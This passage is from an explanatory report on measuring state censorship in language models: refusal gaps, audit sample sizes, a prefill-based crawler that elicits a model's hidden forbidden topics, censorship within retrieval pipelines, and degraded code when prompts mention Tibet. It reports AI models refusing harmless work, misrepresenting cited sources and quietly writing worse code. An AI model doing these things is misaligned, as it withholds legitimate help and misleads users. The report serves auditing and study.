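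For every other topic, at least one keyword appeared in R1's reasoning, but in 72 cases, about 11% of the total, none of its keywords appeared in the final answer. This happened most often with topics about the legal system, politics and history, and never with the 15 topics on the environment and rural life or the 22 on technology and science.

The 72 cases probably include some ordinary refusals, because a stock refusal also omits the topic's keywords. This would help explain why Qiu and colleagues counted only 12 blocked topics while Naseh and colleagues, using topics from the same archive, found heavy censorship in R1. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and empty replies as blocks, whereas Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock pro-government answers as censorship.

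As a control, Qiu and colleagues used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, and found no lost keywords. Twenty topics are too few to make this strong evidence. If R1 dropped the keywords for 11% of all topics, sensitive or not, there would be about a 10% chance of finding no losses in 20 (0.89 to the twentieth power). However, a more sensitive measure, the share of keywords in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, differed significantly between the two sets of topics.

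The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" appeared in V3's answers but were often missing from R1's. V3 is a poor standard because it censors some subjects itself and may use different words from R1 for reasons other than censorship.

### Telling political refusals from safety refusals

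Many questions drawn from censored material are also offensive or dangerous, so a model may refuse them for safety reasons. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts) to distinguish such refusals from political censorship. Half of its 3,600 prompts came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half were prompts about China, adapted to six countries.

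The researchers then removed the provocative part of each prompt by using GPT-4o to extract the topic, and asked each model only whether it could answer questions about that topic. They reasoned that a model that still refused was avoiding the subject rather than a harmful request. The table shows the rates of complete refusal, excluding failed replies.

| Model | Refused original prompt | Refused neutral version |
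|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

The Llama 3.1 8B result is unreliable. The model gave an irrelevant or nonsensical reply to 87% of the neutral prompts, and only 3.5% of all its replies were refusals.

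The most useful comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and the distilled DeepSeek model, which was made by training Llama 3.3 70B further. The DeepSeek model refused fewer of the original prompts but about 12 times as many of the neutral ones. A general increase in caution would have raised both rates. However, the totals combine several countries, so they do not show that the extra refusals were about China.

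Yadav and colleagues count any refusal of a neutral prompt as censorship, which is too broad a definition. By that definition, GPT-4o censors 7% of the topics, although nobody has shown that a government required those refusals. The test can also miss censorship, because a model may agree to discuss Tibet and then refuse to answer a specific question about it.

Liu and colleagues designed a stricter comparison. They paired 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity and gave them in English to four Chinese and four American models. For each group of models, they subtracted the refusal rate on the non-political requests from the rate on the political ones. They then subtracted the American result from the Chinese one:

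*D* = (political − non-political) for Chinese models − (political − non-political) for American models.

A large positive *D* means that Chinese models are especially reluctant to answer political requests. If they were more cautious in general, both of their refusal rates would rise and *D* would stay near zero. If all models found political requests harder to judge, the subtraction would cancel that effect. The small number of models limits the conclusion. There are 70 ways to label four of eight models "Chinese", so even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 70 (1.4%) probability of arising by chance.

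### How many questions an audit needs

A small set of questions can produce a large gap by luck. With *n* questions in each group, and independent answers, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is

SE = √[*r*ₛ(1 − *r*ₛ)/*n* + *r*ₘ(1 − *r*ₘ)/*n*].

This is largest when both refusal rates are 50%, where it becomes √(0.5/*n*). The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

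| Questions per group | Worst-case standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 points | ±49 points |
| 32 | 12.5 points | ±25 points |
| 200 | 5 points | ±10 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |

Asking four times as many questions only halves the error. An audit with eight questions per group can detect a total block on a subject but little else.

Frank ran into this problem when he compared 46 models from 28 developers. He first used eight sensitive and eight matched prompts, then repeated the test with 32 of each. Several results changed completely.

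| Model | Gap with 8 pairs | Gap with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu's ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

In the larger test, 38 models gave enough usable answers. Only four had a gap above 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Another four were between 10 and 20 points, and 29 were within 10 points of zero, including the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models. Amazon is an American company, so a gap alone does not prove that a model is following a state order. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may explain its gap.

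He attributes the changes between the two tests to noise, but sampling error cannot explain all of them. A gap of +88 points with eight pairs means that Kimi-K2 refused at least seven of the eight sensitive prompts. If its true refusal rate were 20%, this would happen about once in 12,000 tests. ERNIE's change is even harder to explain. Even if the larger test had kept the original eight results and all 24 added pairs had shown the maximum gap of 100 points, the average would have been 62.5, not 74. Unless many answers were missing, either the first prompts were different or the service responded differently the second time.

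The 32 prompts may also provide less information than 32 independent prompts would, because they cover only eight subjects. If a model refuses one prompt about Tiananmen, it will probably refuse the other three. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per subject and ρ is the correlation between answers on the same subject. With four prompts per subject and a correlation of 0.5, 32 prompts provide as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the worst-case standard error rises from 12.5 to 20 points. It is therefore better to add subjects than to add versions of the same question.

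Repeating a question does not solve this either. Pan and Xu collected 14,500 Chinese answers from DeepSeek by asking 145 questions in each of 100 conversations, and it refused 36% of the time. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that rate would be only 0.4 points. But if DeepSeek always refused some questions and always answered the others, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 4 points. The gap between DeepSeek's 36% and Ernie Bot's 32% might therefore disappear with other questions, but the gap between Ernie Bot and the American models, which refused at most 2.8% of the time, would almost certainly remain.

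When an auditor asks a model the same questions in two languages, only the questions with different results are evidence of a difference between the languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan and found that DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Its author, a member of Taiwan's parliament, takes this and similar results as a sign that Chinese companies deliberately direct propaganda at English speakers.

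The data do not support such a strong conclusion. Even if all the differences ran in the same direction, only four questions would have changed from pass to fail. Four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so one or two such results among 17 models would be unsurprising. Another problem is that the scoring rules, read literally, fail any answer that contains the phrase "One China principle", even one that neutrally attributes the principle to Beijing.

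### Searching for topics nobody has listed

With a fixed list of questions, an auditor can find only the restrictions they already suspect. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding others, the Iterated Prefill Crawler. It works like a web crawler, which follows links from each page to new ones.

The program starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic". It asks the model about this phrase and writes the first words of the model's reply, such as the beginning of a list of forbidden topics. The model usually completes the list because language models continue whatever text they receive. The program keeps up to ten terms and removes those that mean the same as earlier ones.

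The program then checks whether the model refuses each new term, since a model could wrongly list topics that it discusses freely. It has the model write six requests about the term and submits them without the prepared opening. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of the requests, the term counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round. At the end, another model groups similar terms into topics.

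Rager and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 3 8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics that the model should refuse. In their summary, the researchers report that the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Simply asking the model for its forbidden topics found 28 and needed fewer prompts.

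The crawler was much more useful with a distilled 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When asked directly, this model listed refused topics such as weapons and fraud but almost nothing related to Chinese politics. The crawler found that it also refused subjects including Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, censorship and the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's own list therefore left out most of the topics that matter for a censorship audit.

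It also revealed a problem with R1-1776, which the American search company Perplexity had made by retraining R1 to remove its censorship. The full-precision model refused none of the Chinese political topics, but an 8-bit version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of them. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was offering the 8-bit one through its API. It fixed the problem by April 2025. An audit should therefore test the exact version that customers use.

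The crawler needs an API that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer at the time. It also searches only for refusals, so it would miss any topic on which the model always gives the official account. Auditors could use the crawler to find topics and then write matched questions for each.

### Audits of models released in 2026

Newer audits still find large gaps in some Chinese models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, which are campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, which could reflect either better safety training or censorship. To distinguish between these explanations, the benchmark compares compliance on benign political prompts with compliance on prompts critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign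 prompts and 18% of the critical ones, a drop of 78 percentage points. The drop was 64 points for Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Compliance dropped by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, so criticism of a government does not by itself make a prompt hard to answer. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical prompts (83%) than with the benign ones (70%). Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer. If *InfoOps Bench* counted these as failures to comply, the filter explains at most 27.5 points of Kimi K3's 64-point drop, and the model itself must account for the rest.

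The German company Aleph Alpha published a broader benchmark in September 2026, covering 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. The other answers repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Two models with the same share of balanced answers could therefore behave very differently, since one could mostly repeat doctrine while the other mostly refused.

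Interpretic AI reused Pan and Xu's questions in October to test Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an AI judge classified 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) as censored. This figure is not comparable with the much lower refusal rates that Pan and Xu reported, because a judge looking for censorship can also count omission and reframing. Interpretic AI did not name the judge or mention any human checks.

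The company also stood to gain from a high figure, because it was releasing an uncensored version of the model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication by 1 November.

Not every new Chinese model avoids criticism of the government. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked models hundreds of questions in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and human rights groups. The testers also varied what they told each model about the user and whether the model ran inside an agent, software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps.

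Ozerov scores answers for "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably or sides with state authority. This score captures reframing, but it also mixes facts with opinions. The Chinese government is sometimes correct on a factual question, and a model that gives the same answer is not censoring anything. An auditor using such a score to measure censorship would need to separate questions that have a documented answer from those that ask for a judgment.

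## Effects on retrieval-augmented generation and AI search

If a censored model's training left out an event or taught it the official account, retrieval can supply an independent report for it to answer from. This works only if the report gets through every step between the question and the answer, and restrictions can act at each step.

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant what happened to Tank Man, and the assistant searches an archive that contains a good newspaper article about him. A typical RAG system handles the question in six steps:

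1. A language model rewrites the question as one or more search queries.
2. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every passage in the archive.
3. Search software finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's.
4. A ranking model often re-orders these passages, and the system keeps the best few.
5. The generator reads those passages and writes an answer.
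6. The system attaches citations.

| Step | What a restriction could do | What the user would see | Has anyone measured it on restricted subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Soften the query or cancel the search | Milder results, or a stock phrase | Cancelled searches, yes; softened wording, no |
| Embedding | Place the question closer to official texts | Mostly official sources | No |
| Searching | Leave documents out of the corpus or the results | A thin or one-sided answer | Partly |
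| Ranking | Push a document below the cut-off | The same as if the document did not exist | No |
| Writing | Refuse, omit or reframe | A refusal, or an answer that does not match its sources | Not with the documents held constant |
| Citing | Hide the links | Few sources or none | Yes, when the service blocks the answer |

### Rewriting, embedding and ranking

A chatbot that rewrites a user's question before searching could soften it, for example by changing "Tiananmen massacre" to "1989 political incident". The results would still look relevant, so the user would have no reason to suspect the query. Ablove and colleagues could see the search queries in the network traffic of the Chinese chatbots they tested. Baidu-Chat searched for the user's exact words, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao used slight variations. They were studying where blocking happens and did not report whether the variations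 were milder than the originals, but they released the raw traffic, so others could check.

Rewriting a query can also help a filter detect a censored topic. In one test, Kimi was asked "Who is 'knat nam'" and told to reverse the letters of each word. It decoded the name, searched for "Tank Man" and then blocked the exchange. A filter that only compared the user's own words with a keyword list would have missed the reference.

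A very small bias in embedding or ranking can matter because the system keeps only a few passages. Suppose it gives the generator the top ten, and a newspaper article ranks tenth with a similarity score of 0.71, while the eleventh passage scores 0.70. If the embedding model lowered the article's score by 0.02, the generator would not receive the article.

Yang and Roberts showed with Baidu Baike that embeddings of single words can absorb political associations from censored text. Their result does not show that censored text changes how a modern embedding model ranks whole documents.

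No one appears to have published a test of embedding or ranking models on state-restricted subjects. The closest is *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), which tests six retrieval methods for a left or right lean in American politics. They include Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and BM25, an older method that matches words without a neural network. It measures lean as the share of right-leaning articles among the top results minus the share of left-leaning ones.

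The same measure would work for censorship. If the top *k* results contain *o* official documents and *i* independent ones, then

lean = (*o* − *i*)/*k*.

A top ten with six official documents and two independent ones would have a lean of 0.4. This number would mean little by itself, because any method would return mostly official documents if the corpus contained little else. The tester would need to run several embedding models on the same corpus, with BM25 as a baseline, and include matched questions on unrestricted subjects. If a model's lean towards official documents exceeded BM25's only on restricted subjects, that would be good evidence of a bias in the embedding.

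### Blocking before and after the search

Ablove and colleagues tested five chatbots in March 2025. Only Baidu-Chat blocked exchanges after announcing a search but before returning the results. It did this 38 times, on 10 of the 240 question versions. Each of those 10 versions contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block on its own, so this filter works much like an input filter.

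Blocking after the search was more common. Kimi did this 121 times on 30 versions, almost a third of its blocks, and Baidu-Chat 69 times on 28 versions. DeepSeek did it occasionally. A company might add a filter at this stage because a harmless question can bring up forbidden documents. But the traffic does not show which text the filter checks. In the "knat nam" case, either the search results or Kimi's own rewritten query could have triggered it.

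When a service blocked an exchange at this stage, it had already sent the browser every link it had found, so the user saw a refusal while the list of relevant pages remained hidden in the browser's traffic. Kimi fetched 27 links per question on average, Baidu-Chat about 24 and DeepSeek 18.

Two services also favoured their owners' websites. Baidu-Chat returned a baidu.com link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's search results came from toutiao.com, the news platform of its owner, ByteDance. The motive may be commercial rather than censorship, since companies have business reasons to keep users on their own pages. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 32% of Baidu's ordinary search results linked to its own properties, compared with 8% for Google. Even a commercial preference can bring censored text into an answer. Baidu's encyclopedia, for instance,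 accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects.

Seven of the 33 domains that appeared most often in the chatbots' results are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and China Digital Times. Qwen retrieved Wikipedia in 373 attempts and answered 339 of them. Kimi blocked 41% of the attempts in which it retrieved Wikipedia, compared with 33% of all its completed searches. Questions that lead to Wikipedia may be more sensitive on average, so this difference does not suggest that Kimi blocks an answer because of the site it used. The main test ran from the United States, and the services may retrieve different sites for users in China.

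A missing citation is weak evidence of censorship, because AI search services often cite few or no sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2025) compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. With so few sources per answer, though, losing a single independent source matters more than it would on a page of ten links.

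Two audits from 2026 examine the sources that Chinese AI search displays, but neither focuses on restricted subjects. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) used general questions in English and Chinese. They concluded that how similar two answers are and how much their sources overlap are separate matters, so comparing only the answers can miss a change in the sources.

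*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) studies how visible brands are in Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. It sent each query three times through each service's website and app, and saved the full text of every page the answers cited. The same method could show whether answers to sensitive questions leave out what their sources report.

### Why the answer rates do not show that searching caused blocking

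All five chatbots could decide not to search, even with web search switched on. Ablove and colleagues compared how often each service answered with and without a completed search, excluding questions that the input filter had blocked. They counted an exchange as answered if no filter blocked it, even if the model itself wrote a refusal.

| Service | Completed a search | Answered after a completed search | Answered without one |
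|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 89% | 65% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 22.4% | 88.3% |
| Doubao | 60% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Kimi | 81% | 67% | 90.9% |
| Qwen | 98% | 94.7% | 80% |

DeepSeek is far less likely to answer when it searches, and Baidu-Chat is far more likely to. These figures cannot show that searching caused the difference, because the services chose which questions to search for. Searching could plausibly cause blocking, since a model that has just retrieved a *New York Times* article is more likely to write something that the output filter forbids.

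That choice alone could produce almost exactly DeepSeek's answer rates, even if searching had no effect. Suppose a service blocks 90% of highly sensitive questions and 5% of milder ones, whether or not it searches. If 85% of the questions it searches for are highly sensitive, compared with 8% of the rest, it will answer 23% of the questions it searches for and 88% of the rest.

Another problem is that each service's input filter blocked a different set of questions. Because the comparison leaves those questions out, the remaining ones are not equally sensitive across services.

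Unlike the other figures in its column, Baidu-Chat's 2.2% covers about 133 attempts in which the service announced a search and then abandoned it. In 38 of them, it abandoned the search because it was blocking the question. Excluding those hardly changes the result, since Baidu-Chat answered only three of the other 95. The rate is most likely low because Baidu-Chat abandoned searches on questions it had already flagged as sensitive, but the traffic does not prove this.

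DeepSeek's figures are also inconsistent. Its percentages imply about 230 output blocks among the roughly 1,100 attempts that passed the input filter, but elsewhere the study gives 230 as the total for all types of DeepSeek block, of which 62%, or 143, were output blocks. The corresponding figures for Baidu-Chat and Kimi agree. The size of the gap between DeepSeek's two answer rates is therefore uncertain.

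To find out whether searching causes blocking, a tester would ask each question several times with search forced on and several times with it forced off, in random order. A service that doesn't search cannot block after a search. Ablove and colleagues note that users can therefore avoid such blocks by switching search off, although the answers then draw only on what the model learned in training.

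### When the retrieval corpus is state media

A state can also affect an unrestricted model's answers through the documents the model retrieves. Li and colleagues tested this with WorldStateMedia, their collection of about 58 million deduplicated state media articles. Their 720 questions, written in English and the claimants' languages, asked which claimant country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The four models that generated answers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Cohere's Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024.

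The researchers varied the retrieved articles in two ways. First, the articles came either from the countries' English-language output, which mainly addresses foreigners, or from their output in other languages. Second, the system searched either the media of one country, matched to the language of the question, or the pooled media of all the claimants. For a question in Russian about Crimea, for example, it would search only Russian outlets in the first case and both Russian and Ukrainian outlets in the second. With four models, this gave 16 settings.

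Li and colleagues used three scores:

- **Agreement with Wikipedia** is the percentage of territories for which the English answer names the same country as Wikipedia.
- **Consistency** is the percentage of pairs of languages in which the model gives the same answer.
- **Geopolitical bias** compares languages. If *C* is the rate of agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N* is the average rate in the other claimants' languages, the bias is (*C* − *N*)/*N*.

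Suppose Wikipedia assigns an island to country A, and the model answers "A" in English and in A's language but "B" in B's language. The first score is 100 because the English answer matches Wikipedia. Consistency is 33 because only one of the three pairs of answers matches. If answers across many territories agreed with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 50% in the others, the bias would be 60%, because 80 is 60% higher than 50.

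Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 settings, made little difference in six and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight settings and left the other unchanged.

The answers differed most between languages when the system retrieved one country's English-language media. The bias then exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, meaning answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other languages. Li and colleagues suggest that English-language state media may be more polarising, or that the models may adopt a slant more readily from English text, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

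Pooling the claimants' media made every model more consistent and less biased than using one country's media, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. An operator who adds competing accounts to a corpus may therefore get the same answer in every language, but that answer may be no closer to Wikipedia's.

Li and colleagues call the first score "factuality", which overstates what the test shows. Retrieving Wikipedia predictably raises agreement with Wikipedia, because it gives the model the reference answers. The researchers note that Wikipedia is only a single source, because all its articles follow the same editorial rules. There is also often no neutral fact about which country a disputed territory "belongs" to. A model that described both claims without choosing might give the most accurate answer available, but the task requires it to choose.

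A change in the answers' agreement with Wikipedia shows that the retrieved articles changed the answers, whether or not Wikipedia is right about a given island. The consistency score, which does not depend on Wikipedia, supports the same conclusion. The experiment cannot establish how often state media made the answers false.

The number of articles each government publishes also affects what a search returns. The part of the collection that Li and colleagues used to compare Russia and Ukraine contains 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the factual statements on most topics related to Crimea. They wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Even a neutral search of this collection would return mostly Russian accounts. The open web is less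 lopsided because it also contains private and independent media, which the collection leaves out.

These generators came from American and Canadian companies, so the experiment tests how documents influence models that no state is known to have restricted on these subjects. Newer models may also resist one-sided documents better, a question Li and colleagues leave to later work.

### Whether a restricted model repeats an uncensored document

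The opposite case matters more to anyone who builds a search tool on a Chinese open-weight model. The search finds the right article in an uncensored corpus, but the generator has learned to avoid the subject. No published study appears to have compared how much restricted and unrestricted models report from the same documents on censored subjects. Evidence from related tests is mixed.

Generators often follow the retrieved documents. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the retrieved text determines the answer even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If this also holds for censored subjects, a retrieved independent article would override the official account.

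DeepSeek-V3 follows the documents it is given on subjects that China does not restrict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on rating more than 6,000 claims about American politics on the six-point truth scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It measured accuracy with macro F1, which averages performance over the six ratings and equals 1 for a perfect score. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. When given up to nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.89 and GPT-4o scored 0.90.

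This was an easy reading test, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and a model could do well by copying it. It is still a useful baseline, because if DeepSeek-V3 failed to report equally clear documents about Tiananmen, a general inability to use documents would probably not be the reason. DeVerna and colleagues also found that the models' own web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online, so finding the right document can be harder than using it.

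R1 may also handle articles on censored topics faithfully when the task is simple enough, since Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when it summarised or translated them. But a RAG system supplies an article together with a direct question, and R1 could treat that prompt as a reading task or as a forbidden question.

Other evidence suggests that supplying a fact is not always enough. *InfoOps Bench* gave models 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as "Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang have been subjected to mass detention". Several Chinese models complied far less often with these claims than with benign political ones, even though they did not have to recall any facts. However, the benchmark asks for help with information operations, and a model that refuses to write campaign material may still answer a question from a news article.

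In one published conversation, a Qwen3 model with web search on called the Xinjiang detention camps a lie made up by Western countries and media. It cited five sources for this answer, including *The New York Times* and the website of the US Director of National Intelligence. A failure in the writing step would look like this to a user, and the citations make it worse because readers may assume the sources support the answer. But this is a single conversation, and the model may have received only titles or short extracts from those pages.

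### How a good retrieval score can hide the failure

A user who gets a poor answer usually can't tell which step failed. For example, *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes DeepSeek's vague replies about a lead-poisoning scandal. The chatbot might have found only official statements, found press reports and ignored them, or not searched at all, and each problem would need a different remedy.

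An invented example shows how the losses combine. Suppose an organisation tests its system with questions that each need one particular document:

- The document is in the corpus for 90% of the questions.
- When the document is there, the system finds it and passes it to the generator 80% of the time.
- When the generator receives the document, it reports the relevant content 60% of the time.

The share of questions for which the document's content reaches the user is

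0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, or about 43%.

Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the step before, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent.

A retrieval score measures only what reaches the generator. In this example, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which looks acceptable even though the system fails more than half the time. Some retrieval tests look only for documents already in the corpus, so they don't count omitted documents as misses and would give a score of 80%.

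Changing the generator would help more here than improving the search. A generator that always reported what it received would raise the success rate from 43% to 72%. Perfect retrieval from the same corpus would raise it to 54%, and completing the corpus would raise it to only 48%.

Some answers will also contain the right facts because the generator learned them in training. If it states them in a share *m* of the cases where it never receives the document, the total becomes 0.432 + 0.28*m*. An unrestricted generator with *m* = 0.5 would reach 57% if everything else stayed the same. One that suppresses the subject would have *m* close to zero, so it would lose accuracy both when the search succeeds and when it fails.

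### A test that holds the passages fixed

A tester can measure the generator's part directly by skipping the search and giving every model the same passages. The document is then always present and found, so the first two probabilities equal 1, and anything missing from the answer was lost when the model wrote it.

One model's score on restricted subjects isn't enough, because the passages might be hard to read or the questions badly worded. The tester therefore needs matched questions, with passages of similar length and clarity, and a comparison model that does not have the restriction. Let *g* be the share of answers that report the key content of the passage. The effect of the restriction then comes from the same double subtraction that Liu and colleagues used for refusals:

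*D* = (*g*matched − *g*restricted) for the tested model − (*g*matched − *g*restricted) for the comparison model.

These invented results show how it works:

| Model | Matched subjects | Restricted subjects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Comparison model | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

The comparison model also does slightly worse on the restricted subjects, which suggests those passages are a little harder. Subtracting its drop from the tested model's drop leaves *D* = 28 points. If the tested model were just bad at using documents, it would do poorly on both kinds of subject and *D* would stay near zero. With 200 questions in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points, assuming the answers are independent.

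The best comparison model would differ from the tested one only in the restriction. DeepSeek's R1 and *R1 1776*, a version that Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship, come close to this. Perplexity evaluated its version on more than 1,000 examples of sensitive subjects, but this does not establish how the model uses documents. According to OpenRouter's page for *R1 1776*, the model works offline and does not use Perplexity's search system. The retraining could also have changed how R1 reads documents in general, which the tester could check with the matched questions. The tester should use the full-precision version, since Rager and colleagues found that some refusals returned in a compressed one.

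Some of the matched subjects should be non-political, because sensitive topics in other countries can also trigger official Chinese messaging. When CEIAS tested four Chinese models, they gave clear answers to questions about culture, geography or education for almost every country, but not for Taiwan. Even a question about Taiwanese food could prompt a statement that the island belongs to China.

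The test should also run in more than one language. On the ten most sensitive topics, CEIAS found that the share of answers with substantial official messaging rose from 24% in English to 59% in Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-5 rose the most, from 8% to 62%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both languages. The languages of the question and the passage may have separate effects, so the tester would need to test all four combinations of English and Chinese.

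Every model should run with the same instructions and settings, and the tester should report who hosts each one. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two hosted versions of R1 on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. One version's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. If a tester ran R1 on one host and its comparison model on another, *D* could reflect the difference between the hosts.

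Evaluators should list the key facts in each passage in advance and record whether the answer states, omits or contradicts them. An answer passes if it reports the article accurately and adds that the Chinese government disputes it, but fails if it gives only the government's position, even while citing the article.

Two further runs would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the models answer without any passages, which shows how much the passages add to what the models would state anyway. In the second, the tester changes a harmless detail in each passage, such as a street name, to one that no model could have learned in training. If an answer repeats the changed detail, the model has used the passage.

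Real searches usually return a mix of sources, so a fuller version of the test would pair each independent passage with an official one and swap their order in half the trials. A model might report an independent article faithfully when that is its only source but leave it out when a state media article is also available.

As a last step, the tester could send the same passages through the maker's own API and save every error message. If the downloaded model's output includes the content but the API returns an error, a filter is probably responsible. If both omit the same facts, the restriction is probably in the weights.

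## Effects on other information work, and what developers can do

Most people who use a language model at work ask it to summarise complaints, translate contracts, sort messages or write code, and never ask about censored topics such as Tiananmen. Censorship affects them only if the model does these tasks worse when the material touches a restricted subject, as a letter from a Tibetan charity might.

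Naseh and colleagues saw no sign of censorship when R1 worked from articles on censored subjects, which is some reassuring evidence for summaries and translations. Moderation is harder to judge because Alibaba keeps its political test questions for its filter, Qwen3Guard, private. A forum that screened comments with Qwen3Guard would have to test for itself whether the filter removes accurate comments about Xinjiang.

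Research on other countries is at greater risk. CEIAS asked four Chinese models, in English, about the Taiwan policies of each of 36 countries. Chinese messaging replaced much or all of the answer 86% of the time for Qwen 3.5, 81% for DeepSeek V3.2, 75% for Kimi K2.5 and 42% for GLM-5. An analyst who used Qwen to compile a table of national positions would get China's position in most rows. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, so the hosts' instructions may have contributed.

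### Less secure code when the prompt mentions Tibet

The most detailed test of a non-political task is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike is an American security vendor, so it benefits when customers worry about insecure code.

Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. They gave R1 each task with 121 different system prompts. The plainest described "a helpful assistant that generates code". Others added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of the additions changed what the code had to do. The researchers sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. They ran R1's full weights themselves so that DeepSeek's filters could not interfere.

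Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike had a person score 85 of the answers, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With the plain prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but doesn't give the rates.

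In one example, R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet with secret values typed directly into the code, and described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". In another, it built a website for a Uyghur community with an administration page that anyone could open. A football fan club's site had less severe flaws.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the task in detail in its reasoning before refusing. Because the requests were harmless and no outside filter was present, this is strong evidence that a restriction in the weights can disrupt ordinary work.

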